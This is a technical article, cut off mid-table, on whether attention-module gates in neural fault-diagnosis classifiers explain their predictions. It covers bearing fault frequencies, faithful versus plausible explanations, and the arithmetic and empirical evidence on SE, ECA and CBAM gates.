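# Attention modules as explanations in industrial monitoring classifiers

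## Fault classifiers, attention modules and what an explanation must show

Industrial fault diagnosis means deciding from measurements whether a machine, process or product is faulty and, if so, how. Researchers increasingly use neural networks that take a measurement and return a label such as "outer-race fault" or "scratch". Many of these networks contain attention modules, small sub-networks that multiply internal signals by learned weights, and papers often present these weights as an explanation of the label. Whether the weights can explain the label depends on how the network uses them and on what an engineer needs an explanation to show.

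### From measurement to label

Most inputs are vibration signals, tables of process sensor readings or inspection images. A vibration signal is a series of readings from an accelerometer on the machine's housing. *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for explaining machine-fault networks, uses stretches of 2,000 readings taken at 12,000 per second, so each input lasts a sixth of a second. A table of process sensor readings has a column for each temperature, pressure or flow in a plant and a row for each time step. An inspection image is a picture or map of a product. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) uses 64-by-64-pixel maps of silicon wafers, in which each pixel shows background, a working chip or a failed chip. The network has to name the pattern of failed chips, such as a scratch or a ring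 at the edge.

Most of these networks are convolutional. A convolution slides a filter, which is a small set of learned numbers, along the input. At each position it multiplies the filter by the readings beneath it and adds up the products, so the result is high where the input resembles the filter. The results for one filter form a feature map. A layer has many filters, and each filter's feature map is one channel of the layer. On an image the filter is a small square that moves in two directions, but on a sensor table it usually spans all the columns and moves down the rows, so after the first layer no channel corresponds to a single sensor.

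In *CS-SHAP*, for example, the network's first layer has 8 filters, each 7 readings long, and keeps the larger of every two neighbouring results, which leaves 8 channels of 997 positions. Six further layers each double the number of channels and roughly halve the number of positions, down to 512 channels of 13 positions. A last convolution reduces the signal to 1,024 numbers, which ordinary layers combine into one score for each class (healthy, inner-race fault, ball fault or outer-race fault). Classifiers usually convert such scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the diagnosis.

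### Three claims about the weights

An attention module computes weights from a layer's activations (the numbers in its feature maps) and multiplies the activations by those weights. The weights, also called gates, are usually between 0 and 1. Channel attention gives one gate to each feature map, while spatial attention gives one to each location, such as a stretch of time or a region of an image.

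The module computes a new set of gates for every input, and they are easy to read. Seeing a gate of 0.9 next to one of 0.1, a reader may conclude that the network relied on one thing and ignored another. That conclusion can mean at least three things, some of them much stronger claims than others.

The weakest claim, the feature claim, is that the gates rank the network's internal features by their importance for the output. The module's design does not guarantee even this, because a gate only multiplies its channel's activations. A channel with a gate of 0.9 passes on almost nothing if its activations are near zero, and later layers can cancel a strong channel or amplify a weak one.

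The input claim is stronger. Under this claim, the gates rank parts of the input, such as particular milliseconds, sensors or corners of the wafer. This treats the gates as attributions, which are scores meant to measure how much each input element contributed to a prediction. The claim therefore requires a way to trace the internal feature back to specific parts of the input, and often there isn't one. For example, a gate on one of 512 channels applies equally at all 13 positions, so it doesn't identify a moment in the signal. Similarly, if a channel mixes every column of a sensor table, its gate doesn't identify a sensor.

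Maintenance engineers would most like to rely on the physics claim, that the top-ranked inputs are the physical signs of the fault, such as the impacts in a damaged bearing or the failed chips along a scratch. This can be false even when the feature claim and the input claim are both true, because a network can rely on something unrelated to the fault. Li and Groth (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, warn that attention weights are "not automatically causal or physically meaningful". They also raise a difficulty specific to connected systems. A stuck valve disturbs temperatures and flows downstream, and a classifier can identify the right fault from those symptoms alone. A ranking that puts a downstream temperature first may then be correct about the model, and the temperature may be a real sign of the fault, yet an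 operator who follows the ranking will go to the wrong equipment.

An attention module that raises test accuracy helps the classifier fit the data, but this doesn't show that its gates explain anything. Li and Groth describe two models that give the same diagnosis, one using the physical path along which the fault spreads and the other using an artefact of the plant's operating mode. The two models could score identically on a benchmark that contains the artefact.

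### The signature of a damaged bearing

To check the physics claim one needs an independent answer, and rolling bearings supply an unusually good one. A ball bearing has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that sits still in the housing, and balls that run between them in a cage. If the track on the outer ring, the outer race, has a pit, every ball that rolls over it gives a small knock. The rate of the knocks is the characteristic frequency of the defect, and it follows from the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed. In the form that *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) gives, with simpler symbols, the rate for the outer race is

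f_outer = (n/2) f (1 − (d/D) cos a)

where n is the number of balls, f the number of shaft turns per second, d the diameter of a ball, D the diameter of the circle through the ball centres (the pitch diameter), and a the contact angle, at which the load passes through the ball.

If the balls roll without slipping, the centre of each ball moves at half the speed of the inner ring's surface, because the inner ring drives the ball on one side while the outer ring is stationary on the other. The cage therefore turns (f/2)(1 − (d/D) cos a) times per second, a little less than half the shaft speed, and n balls pass the pit on each turn.

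The usual test case comes from Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. Case School of Engineering's *Bearing Data Center* describes a 2-horsepower motor and bearings in which the experimenters made small pits by electrical discharge, separately in the inner race, the ball and the outer race. The bearing at the drive end has 9 balls, according to Ndongue Esseme, Kanaa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified approach to failure analysis of ball bearings*. *An Optimal Resonant Frequency Band Feature Extraction Method* supplies the two diameters, 7.938 mm and 39 mm, so d/D is about 0.2035, and the contact angle is zero. The motor turns at about 1,797 revolutions per minute without load, as Case School of Engineering's *Normal Baseline Data* records, which is 29.95 turns per second. Hence

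f_outer = 4.5 × 29.95 × (1 − 0.2035) ≈ 107.3 Hz

or one knock every 9.3 milliseconds. The recordings agree with the arithmetic. *Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with a Spectrum Searching Method* (2015) reports a search between 100 and 180 Hz in an outer-race recording at this speed, with the dominant component at 107.65 Hz.

A pit in the inner race turns with the shaft and meets the balls more often than one in the outer race, so the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus and the rate rises to about 162 Hz. *From Noise to Prognosis* (2026) lists the fault rates for this bearing as multiples of the shaft speed: 3.585 for the outer race, 5.415 for the inner race and 4.714 for a ball.

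Each knock makes the structure ring at a much higher frequency than 107 Hz, and this ringing repeats 107 times a second. The knocks therefore do not produce a strong 107 Hz tone in the raw signal. In the outer-race recording that Chen and colleagues analysed, the ringing lies near 2.9 and 3.4 kHz, so an attribution over the ordinary spectrum can peak around 3 kHz and still match the fault. An attribution over the envelope spectrum, the spectrum of the signal's rising and falling loudness, should peak at 107 Hz and its multiples. An attribution over the raw signal should highlight the impacts, about 18 of them in an input of 2,000 readings.

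### Faithful and plausible

An explanation that matches the characteristic frequency is plausible because it looks right to a bearing specialist. It is faithful only if it reflects what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language-processing systems and noted that an explanation can have either property without the other. The input claim is that the explanation is faithful, and the physics claim adds that a specialist would also recognise the faithful ranking as the fault.

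Suppose a network correctly labels a recording as an outer-race fault, and a heatmap over the envelope spectrum peaks at 107 Hz and its multiples. When an engineer filters out those frequencies, the network's outer-race probability drops sharply. This heatmap is both faithful and plausible.

Suppose that all the faulty recordings contain electrical interference that the healthy ones lack, a possibility that Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) raise in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*. The network can score perfectly by detecting the interference, say a hum at 180 Hz. A map that peaks at 180 Hz is then faithful, but it looks wrong to the specialist because the model relies on interference instead of signs of a fault. For the engineer, it is probably the most valuable map of all, since the problem doesn't show in the accuracy figure. Researchers call such behaviour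 "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language but, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, relied on its questioners' facial expressions.

The Case Western data may contain a real example of this. Chen and colleagues computed attributions over the ordinary spectrum and found that the "healthy" label depended on a steady component at multiples of the shaft speed, prominent at 360 Hz. They treat it as a characteristic of the healthy class, but such a tone is weak evidence about a bearing's condition. Vieira and colleagues note that the data set has only one healthy configuration, so the network may have learned to recognise that particular assembly.

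A different explanation method, applied to the network that detects the hum, could produce a map with its peak at 107 Hz. Impacts are loud, so a method whose scores follow loudness will mark them whether or not the network uses them. The map would then be plausible but unfaithful. If the specialist approves it and the network goes into service, the network will fail on the first machine without the hum. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) gives the reason, which is that the user ends up believing in a rationale that the model does not follow.

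An attention map may also have neither property. For example, it might peak at 70 Hz, where the recording contains only noise and where filtering out that frequency doesn't change the classifier's output. Such a map does little harm if the engineer discards it.

Inspecting attention maps by eye doesn't show which ones to discard. A peak at 180 Hz that shows the classifier using the wrong evidence looks as wrong as a meaningless peak at 70 Hz, and a peak at 107 Hz looks the same whether it is faithful or misleading. Telling them apart requires intervening on the model, for instance by deleting the highlighted input and checking how the predicted probability changes. Even then the evidence is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly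 and the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

### Grad-CAM and Shapley values

Gates compete with methods that researchers designed as attributions from the start. Grad-CAM builds a heatmap for one class from the gradients and activations of a convolutional layer. Write Aₖ(i) for the activation of channel k at position i, N for the number of positions and y for the score of the class. Grad-CAM first gives every channel a weight,

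wₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i)

which is the average sensitivity of the class score to that channel. It then adds up the weighted channels at each position and sets negative totals to zero:

M(i) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i))

A position scores high if channels that raise the class score are active there. Each feature map has one weight wₖ, just as it has one channel gate, but the weight depends on the class in question and on everything the network does after that layer. The module computes the gate during the forward pass, before any class score exists, so the gate is the same for all classes and does not depend on later layers.

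*An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* (2023) is one of several works that apply Grad-CAM to bearings, where the method's resolution is a limitation. In the *CS-SHAP* network, positions in the 512-channel layer are 128 readings (10.7 milliseconds) apart, but impacts at 107 Hz are only 9.3 milliseconds apart, so a Grad-CAM map from that layer cannot separate one impact from the next.

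Shapley-value attribution, familiar through the software SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It credits each input element with the average change in the model's output when that element joins a subset of the others. For element i out of m,

φᵢ = Σ [s! (m − s − 1)! / m!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all subsets S without i, s is the size of S, and v(S) is the expected output when the elements of S keep their values and the rest vary as they do in the data. The number of subsets doubles with every added element, so for inputs of realistic size software has to estimate the sum.

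### What engineers want explanations for

The everyday use of an explanation is to check an alarm. Chen and colleagues point out that users who cannot see the basis of a diagnosis tend to verify it by other means, which raises maintenance costs. If an explanation marks knocks at 107 Hz, an analyst can look for a line at that frequency in the envelope spectrum before anyone stops the machine.

Explanations can also help find the faulty part, which is harder when the label gives only a general condition. The form of the explanation matters here as well as its content. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, observe that a machinist may not be able to tell from a plot of Shapley values whether to replace a cutting tool, or why. They used a language model to turn attributions and trends into written reports,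 which experienced machining engineers preferred to template text in blind ratings. But a better template achieved most of the same gain, so the benefit came largely from organising the evidence.

Explanations could matter most for detecting a model that has learned the test rig. Vieira and colleagues trained each network on just three Case Western recordings, one per fault type, and then varied only the test data. They measured macro AUROC, on which guessing scores 50% and perfect separation 100%. With raw signals as input, the networks averaged 100% on the same bearings under other loads but 63% on bearings they had not seen in training. The features that most influenced the output behaved consistently across recordings of one bearing but not across different bearings, which suggests that the networks had memorised individual bearings. The usual way of testing would have missed this. Of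 18 papers from 2025 that the team checked, 8 split their data at random, 9 split by operating condition and 1 did not explain its split. All but one reported results of 97% or better.

Vieira and colleagues found the problem using a second set of bearings, without attribution maps. A factory often has no second set, and in that case a faithful map might be the only warning. But a map over the ordinary spectrum might not reveal the problem, even if it is faithful. The frequency at which a structure rings after a knock depends on the particular machine and bearing, so a network that has memorised one bearing could rely on its ringing near 3 kHz. The map would then peak in the same band where a specialist expects to see the fault.

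## Channel attention and what its weights measure

The Squeeze-and-Excitation (SE) block is the standard channel attention module, and many later modules are variations on it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017) introduced it for image classifiers in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* and won that year's ImageNet recognition contest with it. They wrote that the block emphasises informative features and suppresses less useful ones, and they called its gates "feature importance values". This is the feature claim from the previous section, and there are several reasons to doubt it in the block's arithmetic.

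### The SE block step by step

Take a layer with K channels and N positions, and write Aₖ(i) for the activation of channel k at position i. The "squeeze" step averages each channel over all its positions:

zₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ Aₖ(i)

The "excitation" step passes the K averages through two dense layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The first layer, with weights W₁, reduces the K numbers to K/r numbers and sets negative results to zero. The second, with weights W₂, expands them to K numbers again. A sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), then turns each result into a gate between 0 and 1:

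g = σ(W₂ max(0, W₁z))

Finally, the block multiplies every activation in a channel by that channel's gate:

Ãₖ(i) = gₖ Aₖ(i)

Suppose an engineer adds an SE block to the bearing network from *CS-SHAP*, after the layer with 512 channels of 13 positions. The block reduces 6,656 activations to 512 averages. With r = 16, the value Hu and colleagues recommend, the first dense layer reduces these averages to 32 numbers and the second produces 512 gates. The two layers contain 2 × 512²/16 = 32,768 weights. Training adjusts these weights together with the rest of the network to reduce the classification error, without any labels for which channels are important.

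Two properties of this design affect how the gates can be interpreted. First, many gates can be high at once, so a gate of 0.9 does not mean that a channel receives 90% of the total weight. Hu and colleagues chose the sigmoid to let the network emphasise several channels together. Second, the average discards position. Shuffling the layer's 13 positions would leave all 512 gates unchanged, so the gates cannot depend on whether a burst of ringing came early or late in the signal.

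### ECA and CBAM

Each SE gate depends on all the channels, by way of the 32 intermediate numbers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *ECA-Net*, objected that this bottleneck makes the link between a channel and its gate indirect. Their module, Efficient Channel Attention or ECA, computes each gate from the average of its own channel and those of a few neighbours in the list:

gₖ = σ(Σⱼ vⱼ zₖ₊ⱼ)

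Here j runs from −(q − 1)/2 to (q − 1)/2, and all channels share the same q weights vⱼ. The value of q is the odd number nearest to (log₂K + 1)/2. For 512 channels, q = 5, so the module has 5 weights, compared with 32,768 in the SE block.

Wang and colleagues compared several designs on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using the 50-layer network ResNet-50. The plain network classified 75.20% of test images correctly, the SE version 76.71% and the ECA version 77.43%. Another version had no learned weights in its attention module. Its gate was σ(zₖ), the sigmoid of the channel's own average, and the network reached 76.00%. A fixed formula based on how active each channel is therefore achieved more than half of the SE block's improvement.

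Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, kept the two dense layers and changed what goes into them. The channel branch of CBAM, the Convolutional Block Attention Module, takes both the average and the maximum of every channel. It passes each list through the same dense layers and adds the results before the sigmoid:

g = σ(W₂ max(0, W₁z) + W₂ max(0, W₁m))

where mₖ is the largest activation in channel k. (A spatial branch follows.) The maximum could matter for signals with short impacts. Consider a channel with an activation of 13 at one position and 0 at the other twelve, and another with an activation of 1 everywhere. Both have an average of 1, so an SE block treats them alike. Their maxima are 13 and 1, so CBAM can distinguish them, although it still discards the position of the peak.

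On ImageNet, Woo and colleagues measured an error of 24.56% for plain ResNet-50. Adding channel attention reduced the error to 23.14% with average pooling alone, 23.20% with max pooling alone and 22.80% with both. They describe channel attention as focusing on "what" is meaningful in an image, which could lead readers to treat a high gate value as a sign of relevance.

Gains of this kind are less dependable on small tasks. *Lightweight Channel Attention for Efficient CNNs* (Kanaparthi and Padamata, 2026) tested the modules on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, had an accuracy of 94.97% without attention, 95.20% with SE and 94.68% with ECA. On MobileNetV2, a network for mobile devices, the figures were 92.63%, 92.80% and 93.10%, so ECA did better than SE there. Each figure comes from one training run, so differences this small could be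 due to chance.

### A gate is one factor in a contribution

If a channel helps the network reach the correct label, a higher gate reduces the error, so training pushes the gate up. This is a reason to expect gates to follow importance, but training can strengthen the channel just as well by adjusting the filters before the gate or the weights after it.

Suppose a layer has two channels with gates of 0.9 and 0.1, and each has an activation of 2. The next layer multiplies the gated activations by 0.1 and 3, then adds them. The first channel contributes 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 to the sum. The second contributes 2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, more than three quarters of the total, despite its low gate. If the second weight were −3, the second channel would instead be the strongest evidence against the class.

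*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that several attribution methods score a group of internal features by multiplying its activations by the model's response to changes in those activations. An attention module computes its gates from the activations, but a gate includes neither the activations themselves nor the model's response to changes in them.

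The gating's effect can also be measured by comparing the sum with and without it. In the example, the sum is 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 3 = 6.2 without gating and 0.78 with it. The second channel accounts for 5.4 of the 5.42 difference. The module therefore had its largest effect through the channel it turned down, which a reader looking for high gates would ignore.

Puhan and Priya (2026), in *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, turned this comparison into a test for real networks. They measured the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival, with a module active and with it bypassed. They then tried to predict the change from the gates, activations and gradients at that layer:

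predicted change = Σ d × (g − 1) × A

The sum runs over all activations A in the layer, where g is the attention weight on each activation and d is the margin's sensitivity to it. The experiments used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and two kinds of attention, including the full CBAM with its spatial branch.

The prediction worked well late in the network. In a ResNet-18 with a single CBAM module, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 1.00 with the module in the last of the four stages and −0.04 with it in the first. This is probably because later layers set negative values to zero, so when a gate moves a value across zero, the sensitivity from before the change no longer applies. The first-stage module switched about 30% of the later units on or off, compared with 8% for the last-stage module.

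For an early layer, even the full product of gate, activation and sensitivity can fail to predict the module's effect on the output, and the gate is only one part of that product. A predictable effect also doesn't imply better accuracy. The last-stage module's effect on the margin was almost perfectly predictable, but the network with it scored 76.45%, slightly below the 76.88% of a network without attention.

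A low gate can also scale down a strong channel that still matters to the classification. In *Linear Context Transform Block*, Ruan, Wen and colleagues (2019) averaged the gates and activations of an SE network over the ImageNet validation images. Channels whose average activation was large in absolute value tended to receive smaller gates. Ruan and colleagues inferred that these channels are generally less useful, perhaps because they contain more noise. But they also found that the gates made the channels more similar in strength, so a low gate may reflect a channel's large activations rather than low usefulness. A channel with an average of 10 and a gate of 0.3 still passes on 3, while one with an average of 1 and a gate of 0.9 passes on 0.9. In a bearing network, the channel that responds most strongly to the ringing after each knock could therefore receive a low gate and still provide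 the main evidence for the fault.

This pattern is the reverse of the one in the weightless variant that Wang and colleagues tested, where a higher average always produces a higher gate. Both designs improved accuracy on ImageNet, so we can't tell from the improvement whether a high gate marks a strong channel or a weak one.

### From a channel to the input

Even a perfect ranking of channels would not rank the inputs. Chormai and colleagues attribute the output to the input in two steps. The first attributes the output to internal features, giving each feature k a score Rₖ. The second attributes each Rₖ to the elements of the input, giving a score Rₚₖ for input element p acting through feature k. At best, a gate could replace Rₖ.

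If channel 200 of the bearing network has a gate of 0.9, an engineer who wants to connect that value to the recording has to find out what makes the channel respond, for instance by tracing its activations back through all the earlier layers. The channel might respond to ringing near 3 kHz, to a steady tone at a multiple of the shaft speed, or sometimes to one and sometimes to the other. Chormai and colleagues note that the neurons of a typical layer don't correspond neatly to separate concepts. Researchers can often recover a meaningful concept as a combination of many neurons, but then no single channel represents the concept, so no single gate measures it.

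Roberts, Tummala and colleagues (2026), in *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation*, make the same point about location. They write that the gates of SE and its variants "carry no spatial semantics", so users have to add a separate tool such as Grad-CAM. To fix this, they divide the feature map into regions and give every channel one gate per region. In one version the network learns the regions, and its region map is available without further analysis. This map shows which positions share a set of gates, but not which region determined the label, because that also depends on the activations and later weights.

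Placing an SE block directly on a table of sensor readings, with one channel per sensor, would remove the need to trace channels back to sensors, because each gate would apply to one measured quantity, such as a temperature or a pressure. It would not solve the problem of the missing factors.

### How gates differ between classes

Hu and colleagues examined their gates in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They chose four dissimilar classes (goldfish, pug, plane and cliff), took 50 validation images of each and averaged the gates of 50 channels at several depths. The network groups its blocks into stages, so SE_4_6 means the sixth block of stage 4.

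In the early block SE_2_3, the average gates were almost the same for all four classes. In SE_4_6 and SE_5_1, much deeper in the network, they differed clearly between classes. In SE_5_2 most gates were close to 1, and a block whose gates all equal 1 has no effect. In the final block, SE_5_3, the pattern of gates was similar across classes, apart from a modest change in scale. Hu and colleagues concluded that these last two blocks matter less than the earlier ones, and found that removing the last stage's SE blocks reduced accuracy only slightly.

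If early gates are the same for a goldfish and a plane, they can't explain why the network chose one label over the other. They may still improve accuracy. Adding SE blocks only to stage 2 reduced the error from 23.30% to 23.03%, and adding them to every stage reduced it to 22.28%. In the layers closest to the decision, the gates are near 1, so they provide almost no ranking of the channels.

The case for reading gates as explanations is strongest in the blocks in between, because their gates carry information about the class. But a module computes its gates from activations that already differ between classes at that depth. A gate that rises for planes may only reflect that plane images activate certain channels. It does not show whether later layers use those channels to recognise planes.

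### Gates that hardly change

*Stripe Observation Guided Inference Cost-free Attention Mechanism* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports stronger evidence against the feature claim. In trained networks, each channel had nearly the same gate for every image, and for most channels the gate's standard deviation across images was close to zero. The paper calls this the Stripe Observation because the gates form stripes when plotted with one row per image and one column per channel. On ImageNet, most gates had settled by the 30th pass through the training data. The pattern appeared in several data sets and training set-ups, but not in spatial attention.

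A gate that is the same for every input cannot explain one particular diagnosis. It also has no meaningful size, because the network can absorb it into the convolution. Write the output of filter k as

Aₖ = Fₖ ∗ x + bₖ

where Fₖ is the filter, x the layer's input, bₖ a constant and ∗ the convolution. If the gate has the fixed value gₖ, then

gₖAₖ = gₖ(Fₖ ∗ x + bₖ) = (gₖFₖ) ∗ x + gₖbₖ

The right-hand side is an ordinary convolution with filter gₖFₖ and constant gₖbₖ, so it needs no gate. The argument still holds if the network sets negative activations to zero before the gate, since multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which values are negative.

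The same step works in reverse, so multiplying a filter and its constant by 9 and dividing the gate by 9 leaves the network's function unchanged. The table applies this to the earlier example, with fixed gates.

| | Activation | Gate | After gating | Next weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, channel 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Original, channel 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
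| Rescaled, channel 1 | 18 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Rescaled, channel 2 | 0.222 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |

The ranking of the gates has reversed, but every contribution has stayed the same. No experiment on the network's outputs could show which set of gates is right.

Huang and colleagues used this property to speed up networks. They replaced the averages that feed the module with a learned list of numbers, which made the gates the same for all images. After training, they merged the gates into the network. On an object detection task with a 101-layer network, average precision (a standard score for finding and labelling objects) was 39.0 without attention, 40.5 with an SE block and 40.2 with constant gates. Constant gates therefore gave most of the benefit in that test.

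Constant gates can still affect the output, as any learned weights do. *Conditional Rectified Flow-based End-to-End Rapid Seismic Inversion Method* (2026) describes a network that reconstructs underground structure from seismic recordings, and reports that replacing the network's learned channel weights with uniform ones lowered a measure of structural similarity by 1.8%. One would expect such a drop if later layers had adapted to each channel's scale, whether or not that scale reflected importance.

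### Reconciling the two observations

The Stripe Observation seems to contradict Hu and colleagues' finding that gates differ between classes and between images of the same class, especially in later layers. Both results come from SE blocks in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Depth may be part of the answer. Hu and colleagues saw little difference between classes in early blocks and near-constant gates in SE_5_2. The stripes that Huang and colleagues show for object detection and segmentation come from the first attention module, where both accounts predict them. But Huang and colleagues state their finding for modules at any depth, so depth alone can't resolve the disagreement.

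Scale may further explain why gates are described as both "nearly constant" and "class-specific". The same gate can fit both descriptions, depending on whether its variation is compared with the differences between channels or with its own average. Suppose one channel's gate averages 0.2 and another's averages 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.03 across images. A plot of all the gates would show two clean stripes. But the first gate could still be 0.17 for every goldfish and 0.23 for every plane, a relative increase of about 35% that would be visible in a plot of class averages.

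Deciding between these explanations would require measuring, for each block, how much of the variation in gates is between channels, between classes and between images of the same class. Replacing each gate with its average over the data set would then show whether its variation across images affects the predictions.

A gate that varies between inputs should be easier to interpret as a ratio to its own average, since the filter can absorb the average level through rescaling, which makes that level arbitrary. A gate of 0.3 that is usually 0.1 has tripled for this input, while a gate that is always 0.9 has not changed. A chart of raw gates for a single vibration recording hides this difference, but an engineer can check for it by computing the same gates for a few hundred other recordings. Even a gate that has tripled is only one factor in the channel's contribution.

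### Gates against saliency scores

Ye, He and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism*, compared gates with other measures of importance. They trained a network with SE blocks and recorded its gates for 10,000 test images. They then computed importance scores for the same features with FullGrad and SmoothFullGrad, two saliency methods based on the gradients of the network's output, and measured how closely the gates and scores agreed for each image.

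Their first measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of feature pairs in the same order in both lists minus the share in opposite order. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For most images it was about 0.05. If there are no ties, about 52.5% of pairs were in the same order in the gates and the saliency scores, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

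The second measure, cosine similarity, was above 0.7 for most images, which sounds like strong agreement. The cosine of two lists a and b is

cos(a, b) = Σ aₖbₖ / (√Σ aₖ² × √Σ bₖ²)

and it is high whenever both lists contain positive numbers of similar size. Take gates of (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) and importance scores of (0.6, 0.4, 0.5). The products add up to 0.24 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.74, and the squares of each list add up to 0.77, so the cosine is 0.74/0.77 ≈ 0.96. But of the three pairs, only the second and third features are in the same order in both lists. Kendall's correlation is therefore (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3.

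A cosine of 0.7 is also about what chance would produce. For two long lists of independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average product is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, so the cosine is about 0.75. The rank correlation is more informative, and it shows almost no agreement.

This is evidence against the feature claim, but not proof. Saliency is only a proxy for what the network depends on, so a low correlation could mean that the gates are wrong, the saliency scores are wrong, or both. FullGrad and SmoothFullGrad also share much of their method and could share its errors. And if the average level of each gate is arbitrary, ranking different channels within one image is a harsh test. A fairer test would follow a single channel across many images and check whether its importance rises when its gate does.

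The closest recent work, by Puhan and Priya, both supports and qualifies this result. They found that the effect of gating on the margin depends on activations and gradients as well as gates, which would help explain why gates alone match saliency so poorly. They also found that gradients give poor estimates of the effect of early modules, so a gradient-based score is a questionable standard for judging gates in those layers.

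### Why attention might still raise accuracy

If gates don't rank features by importance, the gains in accuracy must have another cause. Ye and colleagues proposed that the multiplication itself helps. They trained a small network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy was 79.57% without attention and 80.40% with SE blocks. When they added the gates to the feature maps instead of multiplying by them, accuracy fell to 79.66%, almost the level of the plain network. Removing the step inside the block that sets negative numbers to zero lowered accuracy less, to 80.12%.

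The proposed explanation is that multiplying one function of the input by another makes the network's output vary more smoothly between training examples. Attention reduced one measure of the output's sensitivity to small changes in the input from 974 to 236. Mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels, improved the plain network to 80.34%, but combining it with attention gave only 80.45%. The small additional gain suggests that the two work in a similar way.

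The ablation doesn't rule out the usual account, in which attention selects useful channels. Replacing multiplication with addition removes selection as well as smoothness, because adding a number to a channel doesn't silence it the way multiplying by a gate near zero does. The differences are also under one percentage point on a very small network.

Ye and colleagues have better evidence from networks without any gates. Residual networks normally add each block's output to its input, but Ye and colleagues multiplied the two. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 77.78% to 78.35%, although training became unstable in networks with more than seven such blocks.

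The results with constant gates also complicate this explanation. A gate that is the same for every image only rescales a filter, so it adds none of the extra curvature that Ye and colleagues credit. Yet Huang and colleagues got most of the improvement in object detection with constant gates. They suggest that constant gates make training more robust to noise. On CIFAR-100, they disturbed a 164-layer network by applying a fixed scaling and offset in every normalisation layer. With both set to 0.5, accuracy was 35.77% for the plain network and 72.18% for the version with constant SE gates.

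## Spatial attention and which parts of the input it covers

Spatial gates come closer to the input claim than channel gates do, because each one applies to a location in the feature map, which corresponds to a stretch of the signal or a region of the image. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2021) write in *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* that channel attention determines what to pay attention to and spatial attention determines where. *SCCAM* (2023), which builds CBAM into a fault diagnosis network, goes further and states that users can identify root causes directly by visualising how features contribute to the classification.

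### CBAM's spatial branch

CBAM applies its channel gates first. Write Ãₖ(i) for the activation of channel k at position i after this step, and K for the number of channels. The spatial branch reduces the K activations at each position to two numbers, their average and their maximum:

a(i) = (1/K) Σₖ Ãₖ(i)

b(i) = maxₖ Ãₖ(i)

A convolution then combines these two numbers over a square of 7 by 7 positions, and a sigmoid turns the result into a gate:

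s(i) = σ(Σⱼ [αⱼ a(i + j) + βⱼ b(i + j)])

Here j runs over the 49 offsets in the square, so the branch has 98 weights αⱼ and βⱼ, however many channels the layer has. The module then multiplies every channel at position i by s(i). On a vibration signal, the square becomes a row of 7 positions, so the branch has 14 weights.

The averages and maxima describe how strong the activations are, but not which channels they come from. Suppose a layer has four channels, where the first responds to ringing after an impact and the fourth to electrical hum. Positions with activations (8, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 8) both have an average of 2 and a maximum of 8, so they get the same gate if their surroundings also match. The channel gates can change this by turning the fourth channel down beforehand, but they do so equally at every position. In a residual network, activations can also be negative. A large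 negative activation may matter as much to later layers as a large positive one, but it lowers the average and usually leaves the maximum unchanged.

Woo and colleagues tested a version of the spatial branch that replaces the average and maximum with a learned weighted sum, so that it can learn which channels should count. With a 7 by 7 convolution, its error on ImageNet was 22.90%, compared with 22.66% for the standard design and 22.80% for channel attention alone. Adding the spatial branch therefore reduced the error only in the standard design, which ignores which channel is active, and the reduction was 0.14 percentage points.

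Like the channel gates, the spatial map is the same for every class, because the branch receives no class label when the network runs. If a network gives a recording a 55% probability of an outer-race fault and a 40% probability of an inner-race fault, the same map has to serve as the explanation for both.

### How much of a recording one gate covers

A network for the Case Western recordings, sampled at 12,000 readings per second, might begin with a convolution whose filters are 64 readings wide and move 16 readings at a time (a stride of 16). It would then keep the larger of every two neighbouring results, apply a second convolution of width 3, and pass the output to a spatial module. The table shows how many readings can influence one position, or cell, after each step.

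| Step | Readings covered | Duration | Spacing of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, width 64, stride 16 | 64 | 5.3 ms | 16 readings |
| Pooling by 2 | 64 + 16 = 80 | 6.7 ms | 32 readings |
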